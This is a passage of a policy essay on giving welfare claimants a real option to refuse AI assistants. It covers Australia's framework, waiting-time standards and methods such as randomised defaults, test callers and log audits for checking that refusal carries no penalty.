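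Requiring a fixed number of applications can encourage pointless ones, and it gives a coach less room to recognise that one careful application took a whole day. Still, separation can probably work even when claimants want to show their records, if people without the tool can easily meet the standard of proof. It fails if coaches compare one claimant's log with another's.

### Asking people instead of enrolling them

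Active choice removes the pressure of a default, but the authority still needs to decide what happens to people who don't answer. If it puts them in the AI service, AI becomes the default again, so people who don't answer should be given the human service.

A person should explain the choice, ideally someone whose workload doesn't depend on the answer, because a coach with 177 claimants would like most of them to use an AI assistant. Claimants shouldn't have to give reasons for their choice, because an official who hears a reason can decide that it isn't good enough. They should also be able to change their minds later, whether they accepted or refused. Trying the tool is less risky if they can easily stop using it, and those who refused it in a bad week may later be glad to have it.

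Explaining the opt-out would take coaches little time. If they spent two minutes on it with each of the roughly 3 million claimants whom DWP could require to see a coach, the total would be 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 full-time coaches. DWP had around 17,000 coaches, judging by the National Audit Office's figures.

Australia has written something close to active choice into law. Under the *Social Security Legislation Amendment (Streamlined Participation Requirements and Other Measures) Act 2022*, the notice that requires a job seeker to agree to a plan must offer one that the department develops in communication with her, and may also offer one produced by an automated process. Software may help with either plan, but it may not approve the requirements in the first. A job seeker offered both can choose the first plan, and can switch to it even after accepting the automated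 one. This differs from most opt-outs, which make automation the normal service and a person the exception, because the department must always offer the first plan but need not offer the automated one.

However, the Act sets no deadline for producing the plan made with the department. In Australia's earlier online service, accepting a computer-generated plan was usually the quickest way to get paid. If that is still true, a claimant with no savings will accept one, however clearly the notice explains her options. A better rule would start the payment on the same day under either plan, even if the appointment came later.

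### Moving people who are struggling

When Australia sent a message to people who seemed unable to manage the tool, suggesting that they stop using it, only about a quarter did. An authority could instead move such people to human help automatically. This would reach those who don't read messages or keep putting off the call, but it would also move some who were coping.

The case for moving someone depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose that leaving a struggling claimant in the service is ten times as bad as moving one who was managing well. If p is the probability that she is struggling, the authority should move her when

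10p > 1 − p

which means when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. On these figures, even a crude test would justify moving a lot of people. A simple way to return would strengthen the case further, since an unwanted move would then cost less.

The ratio of ten is invented, though, and could easily be wrong. If the human service requires more appointments, a person who moves there has more chances to miss one and lose money. She may also find it insulting to be judged unable to use a website on the basis of a five-question test. She may be able to manage it with her daughter's help, or slowly through her own determination.

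As a compromise, an official could ring each person the test flags, explain the concern and offer an appointment. The person could decline it and keep using the tool, or have both. If nobody could reach her after several attempts, the authority would assign her an adviser and leave her online account open. It should not add any requirements because she now has an adviser. She would still be free to stay with the tool, and the authority would no longer treat her silence as proof that she is coping.

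### A human route that is as good

A person who refuses an AI tool should be able to have an official do the same task, with the same effect on her payment. If she reports a rent increase by telephone, the extra money should arrive on the same day as if she had used the assistant. The official also needs the authority to complete the request, so that the claimant doesn't have to explain it again to someone else.

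Staffing is harder to get right. In the earlier jobcentre example, the queue almost stopped moving after half the visitors switched to an assistant and the authority cut its advisers from 12 to six. If it had cut only a third of them and kept eight, people who refused the tool would have waited about 5 minutes on average, by the same formula. That is slightly less than the original 7 minutes, even with conversations of 35 minutes instead of 30.

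A waiting-time standard could prevent the larger cut, provided it isn't based on an average, which would hide the few who wait for hours. A better standard would be that nine callers in ten reach a person within ten minutes, with those who hang up first counted as failures. To make the standard more than a target, the authority would have to stop reducing staff if it missed the standard two months running, until it had recovered.

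Australia suggests how badly a human route can fail. In October 2026 DEWR resumed some of the penalties it had paused. It tells people with questions or complaints to ring its National Customer Service Line. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that people routinely wait more than three hours on that line for help with unfair penalties. The Centre issued the statement with four other organisations, all of which want the penalties abolished, and included no waiting-time data. But if the claim is even roughly right, a job seeker with four weeks to reconnect and little phone credit can't rely on the line.

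#### Help from a representative

Many claimants would find it easier to refuse or use a tool if someone they trusted could deal with the authority for them. A welfare adviser might ring to ask why a payment had changed, or a son might report his father's new address.

For Universal Credit, DWP normally discusses a claim with a helper only if the claimant has given explicit consent, saying who the helper is and what DWP may disclose. Consent usually lapses when DWP has dealt with the query, or at the end of the next monthly assessment period if that comes first. With older benefits, DWP could infer consent when an adviser plainly knew the case. The online journal is a convenient place to give consent, but a claimant who needs help because she can't manage the journal may have to phone or visit before anyone can help her.

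Strict consent helps stop a violent partner from posing as a helper to find out where a claimant lives or how much she receives. A standing authorisation could keep most of that protection if it named one person or organisation, expired after a year, ended as soon as the claimant asked and never allowed the helper to change her bank details. The authorisation should also cover the AI tool, so that an adviser could use the tool on her behalf without taking over her account.

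Independent helpers also protect claimants from officials who get the rules wrong, so a published rule about refusal helps more when someone outside the authority can explain it. When the Australian penalties resumed, the Antipoverty Centre published a guide to claimants' rights. In The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026), Mel Fisher, who volunteers on an unemployed workers' helpline, said that people in the system are "often given conflicting stories".

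### Whether a right to appeal is enough

An authority might argue that nobody needs to refuse AI if they can appeal to a person afterwards. Appeals are also cheaper to provide than an opt-out, since only people who are unhappy with a decision will use them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to let AI decide benefit claims if they can appeal.

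A total of 3,249 people took part in three studies. In the first two, participants indicated whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle a claim, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. In the third, participants chose between pairs of AI programs.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
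|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| AI's speed | 1 to 6 weeks faster than 8 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks faster than 4 weeks | 0 to 50% faster than 40 working days |
| Extra wrongful rejections | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |
| Loss of accuracy people would accept | 2.4 points for each week saved | 5 points for each week saved | 0.2 points for each 1% of time saved |

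Roughly half the participants answered for themselves, and the others answered as they thought a member of the other group would. Among those who answered for themselves, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the first American study and 5.7 in Britain. These gaps are modest, but they were in the same direction for every combination of speed and accuracy the researchers tried. In Britain, people on average slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate.

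The third study suggests why claimants differ. They gave speed only about half the weight that other people did, but gave accuracy nearly as much. Officials tend to promote automation as a way to pay people sooner, but claimants evidently find that argument less persuasive than others expect.

People who don't claim benefits also misjudged those who do. In the first study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. For the British study, Dong and colleagues paid people 3p for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average, up to 60p in total. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, whereas claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. People might have tried harder for a larger sum. The third study is less clear-cut, because claimants misjudged how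 much non-claimants cared about accuracy.

The British study found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed claimants' preferences better if they knew a claimant, had received other benefits in the past or expected to claim in the future. An official who designs an opt-out would therefore do better to ask current claimants what they want than to rely on sympathy or her own experience of benefits years ago.

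The researchers told some of the British participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant against the program's decision. A check showed that these participants believed it, but their preferences hardly changed. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers are based, describes a slight increase in trust. However, the paper reports an effect on preferences of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07), which is not distinguishable from zero. The option to appeal may have had a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

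Both the claim and the appeal were hypothetical. The participants were people who take paid surveys online, so the study probably missed many of those who have the most trouble with digital services. It also concerned AI that decides claims, which is more serious than a chatbot that improves a CV. The study is reasonable evidence that people don't regard an appeal as a substitute for a human decision, but it can't establish how many claimants would refuse an optional assistant.

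The stronger reason to keep both the opt-out and the right to appeal is that they solve different problems. An appeal comes after a decision, when the claimant may already be short of money, and she has to notice the mistake before she can challenge it. Many of an advice tool's errors never produce a decision. If an assistant leaves out a deadline and she misses it, she can appeal against the sanction but not against the advice. An opt-out doesn't help someone who stayed in and received a wrong decision, or someone whose human caseworker got it wrong. Legal rights to human review are still worth having for those cases.

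### Australia's Digital Protections Framework

Parliament can require a department to write safeguards, but the department may still not have them in place when claimants need them. The 2022 Australian Act also required the head of the employment department to set out a Digital Protections Framework in a legislative instrument (a set of rules made under an Act). The framework had to cover natural justice (the right to a fair hearing), human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. The Australian Council of Social Service had campaigned for these topics to be included (ACOSS, 2022). The minister at the time, Stuart Robert, said the framework would give people more assurance that the department ran its services ethically.

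The department drafted and consulted on a framework in 2022 and 2023. In July 2023 a Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automation to raise unlawful debts against people on benefits. The department's secretary then postponed the framework to keep it consistent with rules on automated decisions that the government was planning for every department. That November a parliamentary committee urged the department to finish it. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that the committee called the framework "critical" and wanted it to cover the use of personal data within the employment services computer system, which a separation rule also addresses.

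The framework still didn't exist in August 2025, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the secretary had not complied with the Act. Parliament had set no deadline, but the Ombudsman thought more than three years was unreasonable. The department could have issued a framework and revised it later if it clashed with the wider rules. By then almost a third of the job seekers in the main employment service were meeting their requirements online. The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendation to make the framework.

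On 4 August 2026, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the secretary, Simon Duggan, promised a draft framework that month. It appeared on 31 August, and the public had until 28 September to comment. According to DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*, the draft covers the five subjects that Parliament listed and would apply to every employment programme the national government runs. It takes what the department calls a "principles-based approach". The department would update a public register every year to monitor how the principles work in practice. It is now considering the comments and wants the framework to begin in 2027.

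A principle about accessibility will still apply when a new chatbot makes a detailed rule about the old one out of date. But a claimant can't easily use a principle to challenge her treatment. An agency could argue that a three-hour wait is consistent with "services should be accessible", but not with "a person will answer within ten minutes". None of the five subjects is a right to refuse technology, though the 2022 Act separately gives job seekers a choice of plan.

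Much will depend on the register, which the department has yet to design. If it listed each automated system, which officials can see its records, and whether people may refuse it, advocates could compare the entries with what claimants experience. General descriptions of each system's purpose would be of little use to them.

The department resumed some penalties on 26 October without waiting for the framework. It had first changed its software and guidance, and Duggan had said that he would resume penalties only if they operated lawfully. He has kept others on hold until the department builds human involvement into key parts of the decisions, which he expects in early 2027. The government had committed to that involvement in its mid-year budget update for 2025-26. Human involvement is a safeguard, but a narrower one than the framework, which must also deal with privacy and accessibility.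 Cassandra Goldie, who runs ACOSS, said in the Antipoverty Centre's statement that she was deeply concerned that the framework wasn't in place. Parliament would have protected people better if it had barred the penalties until the framework was in place, because the department would then have had a reason to avoid delay.

### Cost, fraud and the people who refuse

The jobcentre example suggests that the government can keep a human route and still make much of the saving from automation, though not all of it. This partly answers the objection ministers may raise, that a human route defeats automation's purpose of saving money. Costs will be higher where few people remain in the human service, because even a quiet office needs somebody at the desk. In those places, the authority could combine small offices' phone lines or send an adviser on certain days. If it still can't afford to serve people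 who refuse the tool, it can make the tool compulsory and defend that decision openly. It shouldn't call the tool optional while relying on long queues to deter people from refusing it.

Fraud control is a better reason to limit choice, since people who are cheating would be the first to opt out of a check. The safeguards here cover tools that claimants use for themselves, so they do not affect ordinary checks. Keeping an assistant's records separate from those checks could occasionally mean missing someone who was secretly working full-time. An investigator who already had specific grounds for suspicion could ask for the records under a legal power. Routine searches of everyone's conversations would catch a few more people, but honest claimants would soon stop asking the assistant about their earnings and make more mistakes as a result.

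When people cannot refuse a check, other safeguards need to be stronger. In its 2019 draft guidelines, the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, said that the lack of an opt-out can raise the risk an algorithm poses to human rights. Amsterdam's experience supports this. The city piloted Smart Check, a program that gave benefit applications a risk score and sent the high-scoring ones to staff for investigation. The Max Planck Society reports that it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025. Testing the scores for bias and telling people why they were under investigation might have been a sensible remedy, but letting people opt out would not have been.

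The most troubling objection is that an opt-out could harm the people it is meant to protect. Older people, people with poor English and people who left school early were more likely to leave Australia's online service. If the same groups refuse AI, a government may improve the assistant every year while they rely on a helpline that hasn't changed in years. Some will also have refused because they were afraid of AI, when a short demonstration would have reassured them.

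The older service isn't necessarily worse. In Australia's earlier trial, people who stayed online for the full six months seemed to do slightly worse than people who had a provider throughout, though the groups were small. Where the software is better, the authority can give it to advisers too. A claimant who doesn't want to type her history into a chatbot could then sit with an adviser who uses one to search for vacancies or check a rule. The adviser would need her agreement before entering any personal details, but could do much of the work without them.

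## How to test whether an opt-out works

Suppose a benefits authority adopts these safeguards and finds, a year later, that 5% of claimants have refused its AI assistant or stopped using it. The rate could be this low because most claimants are satisfied, because they don't know they can refuse, or because they are afraid to.

At American airports, for example, the Transportation Security Administration scans travellers' faces at checkpoints and says that they can decline. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) analysed 420 travellers' accounts from 91 airports in *Comply to Fly?*. Of the 174 who hadn't asked to opt out, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said officers had scanned them before they could ask, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The other eight gave none of these reasons. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, recruited the respondents through its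 website, newsletters and social media, so the proportions can't be generalised to all passengers. Even so, an official who counted only opt-outs could not have distinguished the eight from the other 166.

### Awareness and fear

An authority can separate satisfaction from ignorance and fear by asking claimants two questions. "Awareness" is the share who know they can refuse the tool. "Belief in a penalty" is the share of those people who think that refusing would count against them. Among people who use the tool,

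informed users = awareness × (1 − belief in a penalty)

is the share who know they can refuse and don't expect to suffer for it. The table gives invented figures for three jobcentres with the same opt-out rate.

| Jobcentre | Opted out | Awareness among users | Belief in a penalty | Informed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 5% | 86% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 70% | 27% |

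Jobcentre B needs to tell people that they have a choice. People at jobcentre C already know this, so another leaflet would change little unless it gave them reason to believe that refusing was safe.

Fair Start Scotland, a voluntary employment programme, told people that their decision about joining would not affect their benefits. The Scottish Government's *Fair Start Scotland Evaluation Report* (2026) found that 80% of participants from 2023-24 knew that the programme was voluntary, 12% thought they had to take part and 9% didn't know. An earlier Scottish Government evaluation, *Fair Start Scotland*, found that only 5% of people who joined in the second half of 2020 or early 2021 had thought it was compulsory. Some of the later group may have forgotten what they were told, since they answered about a year and a half after joining. Still, the assurance evidently doesn't reach everyone,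 and it reached some groups less well. Among minority ethnic participants, 19% didn't know that joining was voluntary, compared with 5% of white participants.

Both surveys covered only people who had joined, so they can't show what people who refused believed. A survey about an AI tool should include people who refused it and people who abandoned their claims. It should also avoid leading questions such as "You know the assistant is optional, don't you?", which prompt people to say yes and so overstate how many knew.

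### Reaching a person

Some claimants know they can refuse but can't easily get help any other way. For people who seem unable to manage the tool, the authority can measure

transfer rate = people who got help from an official within 28 days ÷ people flagged as struggling

In Australia's online service, about a quarter of the people flagged by the first assessment moved. An authority could raise this rate without helping more people. Suppose it flags 1,000 people and 270 move, a rate of 27%. If it then flags only the 300 with the most obvious difficulties and 150 of them move, the rate rises to 50%, but 120 fewer people get help. The authority should therefore publish how many people it flags and how many move, as well as the percentage.

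The waiting-time gap is the time a claimant needs to complete a task with a person minus the time she needs with the tool. The authority should measure both times from her first request for help until it has finished the task. It should report the median and the wait of the slowest tenth, and count the people who gave up separately.

An accurate figure can still mislead. The US Social Security Administration reported that callers waited an average of 7 minutes in September 2025. Auditors confirmed its data in SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), but they explained that the agency counted anyone who accepted its first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took about 62. For the overall average to be 7, roughly 37% of callers must have stayed on hold,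 so the average time to reach a person was about

0.37 × 19 + 0.63 × 62 ≈ 46 minutes

Even this leaves out callers who never reached anyone. About 25 million calls that year ended without service, some because the agency cancelled callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day.

Waits can be far longer when the human route is a fallback for failed software. In 2021 many American states used the company ID.me to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefit. Between 10% and 15% of users couldn't verify themselves by facial recognition and had to video-call an employee. In April 2021 the average wait for a call was over four hours in 14 of 21 states, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). The average was six minutes in New Jersey, which also let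 people prove their identity in person through another company. That option may have shortened the queue, but one state isn't enough evidence to establish that it did.

### The gap in sanction rates

The most direct sign that refusal is unsafe would be a higher sanction rate among refusers. If p is the share of a group who are sanctioned and n is the number of people in it, the gap and its 95% confidence interval are

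(p_refusers − p_users) ± 1.96 × √[p_refusers(1 − p_refusers)/n_refusers + p_users(1 − p_users)/n_users]

Suppose an authority sanctions 50 of 1,000 people who use the AI (5%) and 70 of 1,000 who refuse it (7%). The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 4.1. Refusing might make no difference, or it might nearly double the risk of a sanction. The authority therefore can't conclude that refusing raises the risk, but it also can't conclude that refusing is safe just because the difference isn't statistically significant.

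With 4,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But if only 5% of claimants refuse, the authority has to offer the tool to 80,000 people to get 4,000 refusers. A local pilot with 5,000 claimants would have 250 refusers.

Even a clear gap may not show that coaches punish refusal, because refusers differ from users. Suppose the authority sanctions 9% of people without home internet and 4% of everyone else, whether or not they use the tool. If 60% of refusers and 20% of users have no internet at home, the rates are

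refusers: 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 4% = 7%

users: 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4% = 5%

The whole gap appears even though nobody has punished anyone. Analysts could also miss a real penalty if the people who dare to refuse are mostly confident and never miss an appointment, because their sanction rate could still be low. Analysts can compare people with similar internet access, age and health, but they can't adjust for things nobody recorded, such as how well a claimant gets on with her coach.

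### What random assignment adds

Random assignment deals with this problem because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. An authority can't order people to refuse, but it can randomise something that affects how many refuse.

An authority can test an opt-out by randomising the default. It enrols half of new claimants in the AI tool automatically and lets them leave. It asks the other half to choose, and gives them the human service if they don't answer. Suppose 5% of the enrolled group end up without the tool, against 40% of the group asked to choose. The default has kept about a third of claimants in a service they would not have entered by themselves. Some of the 40% never answered, so the authority should report explicit refusals separately from silence. If the two figures were 5% and 7%, the default would have little effect.

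The authority could also randomise what it tells people. A third of claimants get the usual notice, a third get a notice that states plainly that they can refuse, and a third get the plain notice with a promise that refusing can't affect their payments. If 5%, 9% and 17% refuse, respectively, the plain notice has added 4 points by informing people that they can refuse, and the promise has added 8 more by reducing fear. The promise must be true, so a rule protecting people who refuse has to be in force before the trial starts. Otherwise the researchers would be encouraging people without savings to take a risk they had been told did not exist.

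The table shows how to interpret the effects of the promise.

| Refusals | Sanctions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | No clear change | Fear had kept people using the tool, and the trial found no sign that refusing costs them money |
| Rise | Rise | Refusing may cost people money, so the authority should stop making the promise and find out why |
| No clear change | No clear change | People were content, or didn't read or believe the promise; a survey of beliefs can tell which |
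| No clear change | Rise | Some people may have misread the promise, for example as permission to skip appointments |

If both rise, something other than punishment could still be the cause. For example, the assistant might remind users about appointments, so people who refuse it would miss more of them. The authority could rule out this explanation by sending everyone the same reminders.

Fear is much cheaper to measure than punishment. With 500 people in each group, the promise's effect on refusals, a rise from 9% to 17%, would be hard to put down to chance. But even the plain notice and the promise together have changed the behaviour of only 12 people in every 100. If refusing adds 2 points to a person's risk of a sanction, the sanction rate for the whole group rises by only

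0.12 × 2 = 0.24 points

The trial would need around 135,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a rise from a rate of about 5%. The default trial would need about 16,000 in each group, because it changes what 35 people in every 100 do. DWP could run either trial nationally, but finding "no clear change" in the sanctions of a few thousand claimants would give almost no evidence about whether refusal was safe. Other checks are more informative for a small pilot.

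### Test callers

A test caller rings the authority like any other member of the public and records what happens. UnidosUS, a Hispanic civil rights organisation, tested Florida's Medicaid helpline this way for *One Year Later* (2025). Two staff members made 173 calls in English and 175 in Spanish, at the same four times each weekday and with the same menu choices. English callers waited 13 minutes on average and Spanish callers 54. The line cut off 5% of the English calls and 45% of the Spanish ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Repeating the test also showed that the average English wait had fallen from 66 minutes in January 2024.

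Those callers hung up as soon as a person answered, to avoid taking time from people who needed help. A caller testing an opt-out would have to stay on the line, say she would rather not use the assistant, and note whether the official accepted this, asked for a reason or mentioned her payments. The airport survey suggests what such callers might hear. Of the 237 travellers who asked to refuse a scan, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and the rest were unsure. Across the whole survey, 23 people said officers had given them false information, such as telling them the scan was compulsory.

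British jobcentres have used test visitors and callers. Hansard (2003) records that a "Mystery Shopping programme" measured their service against defined standards. Such a programme would detect pressure to use an AI tool only if one of the standards forbade it. Testing a work coach's behaviour is harder than testing a helpline, because the tester needs a realistic claim and the coach may recognise a fake one.

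### Access logs and sanction files

If a separation rule bars coaches from an assistant's records, an auditor should be able to tell from the access log whether they obey it. The auditor can list every official who opened a record and ask each one why, starting with records opened shortly before a sanction.

Logs need to be checked as well as kept. In September 2023 Norway's data protection regulator inspected NAV, the country's labour and welfare authority. It found NAV's access controls and log checks unsatisfactory and fined it about €1.7 million (EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues fine and orders to Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration* (2024)). According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, NAV did not check its logs systematically. A newsletter from NTL, a union with members at NAV, describes seven managers who had looked up their own staff, in one case 500 times.

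NAV's director denied that too many employees had access. EDRi's *The privacy saga with Norwegian Social Service continues* quotes a claimants' campaigner who knew someone with more than 8,600 log entries in five years. Many of those entries may have been legitimate, so the auditor needs to know the reasons for them as well as the number. An audit would also miss a coach who asked the claimant to show him her phone.

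Sanction files can reveal what official statistics leave out. From June 2013, DWP recorded refusal to follow a direction about Universal Jobmatch as a separate reason for referral (DWP, 2014), so anyone with the database could count those cases. A dispute about a new tool might be much harder to find. DWP records about 90% of Universal Credit sanctions as missed interviews, though Webster (2026) doubts those records. If a coach called a claimant in to ask why she had no log from the AI assistant and she didn't come, the file would be about a missed interview.

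Reviewers should read the journal messages and the coach's notes as well as the recorded reason. Two people could read each file separately, without knowing whether the claimant had refused the tool, and then compare their conclusions. The review depends on what staff wrote down, so a duty to record reasons, like the one in the Universal Jobmatch guidance released by DWP (2014), would help.

A review that finds no mention of the tool is stronger evidence the more files it covers. If reviewers read n randomly chosen files and none mentions the tool, the share of all files that mention it could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 files, that share could be 1%, or roughly 6,300 of the sanctions DWP imposed in the year to October 2025.

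### Interviews by outsiders

A claimant who is afraid of her coach may not say so to the coach's employer. An outside interviewer can promise not to pass on her name and can ask what led her to think she had no choice. Fair Start Scotland used a research company, IFF Research, for its telephone survey. In separate interviews for the Scottish Government's *Fair Start Scotland* case studies, a very small number of early participants said they had not had a choice about joining. A few interviews can't show how common that is, but they can help identify the conversation or letter that gave people the wrong idea, so that the authority can correct it.

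### Who should hold and publish the results

A benefits department holds most of the data needed to test an opt-out and has an interest in the result. DWP long refused to publish its own study of sanctions and employment, and released it only after the Information Commissioner ruled against the department in 2023, as Olejniczak describes in an article for the Legal Action Group. The study found that sanctions made people less likely to leave Universal Credit for a job taxed through an employer's payroll, according to Disability Rights UK's *Sanctions ineffective as a way of getting people into jobs*. Sometimes the department doesn't have the data. In 2019 DWP said it held no information on how many people claimed Universal Credit offline, according to Disability Rights UK's *DWP doesn’t know which people can’t claim Universal Credit online* (2019).

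Suppliers have an interest too. ID.me told the US tax authority that waits were "about 2 hours". The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found from the company's data that its average wait that month exceeded four hours in most of the states it served.

An outside body, such as a public auditor or a university team with a legal right to the data, should therefore hold the records and decide when to publish. This would also solve a problem that the separation rule creates, since calculating the sanction gap requires someone to know who refused. The tool's operator could send the outside body a coded list of users and refusers, and the department could send its sanctions under the same codes. The outside body would match the two lists and publish only totals, so no coach would learn who had refused.

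It should also settle on its measures before the tool is launched. The Social Security Administration had five commissioners or acting commissioners in the year to September 2025, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that the agency added and removed published telephone figures as its leaders' priorities changed. The agency no longer publishes callback times. Its commissioner said this was to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to a news item on IFP (2025), a New York University website. A claimant choosing between a person and a chatbot needs to know how long the wait for a person will be, even though publishing a long wait might put some callers off.

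An authority could change the results less visibly by counting anyone who ever opened the assistant as a user. A claimant who tried it once, gave up and was then sanctioned would raise the sanction rate for users instead of refusers. The authority could also cite a low number of complaints as evidence that the opt-out works. The Transportation Security Administration received only 97 complaints that mentioned facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, but its complaint system had no category for the subject.
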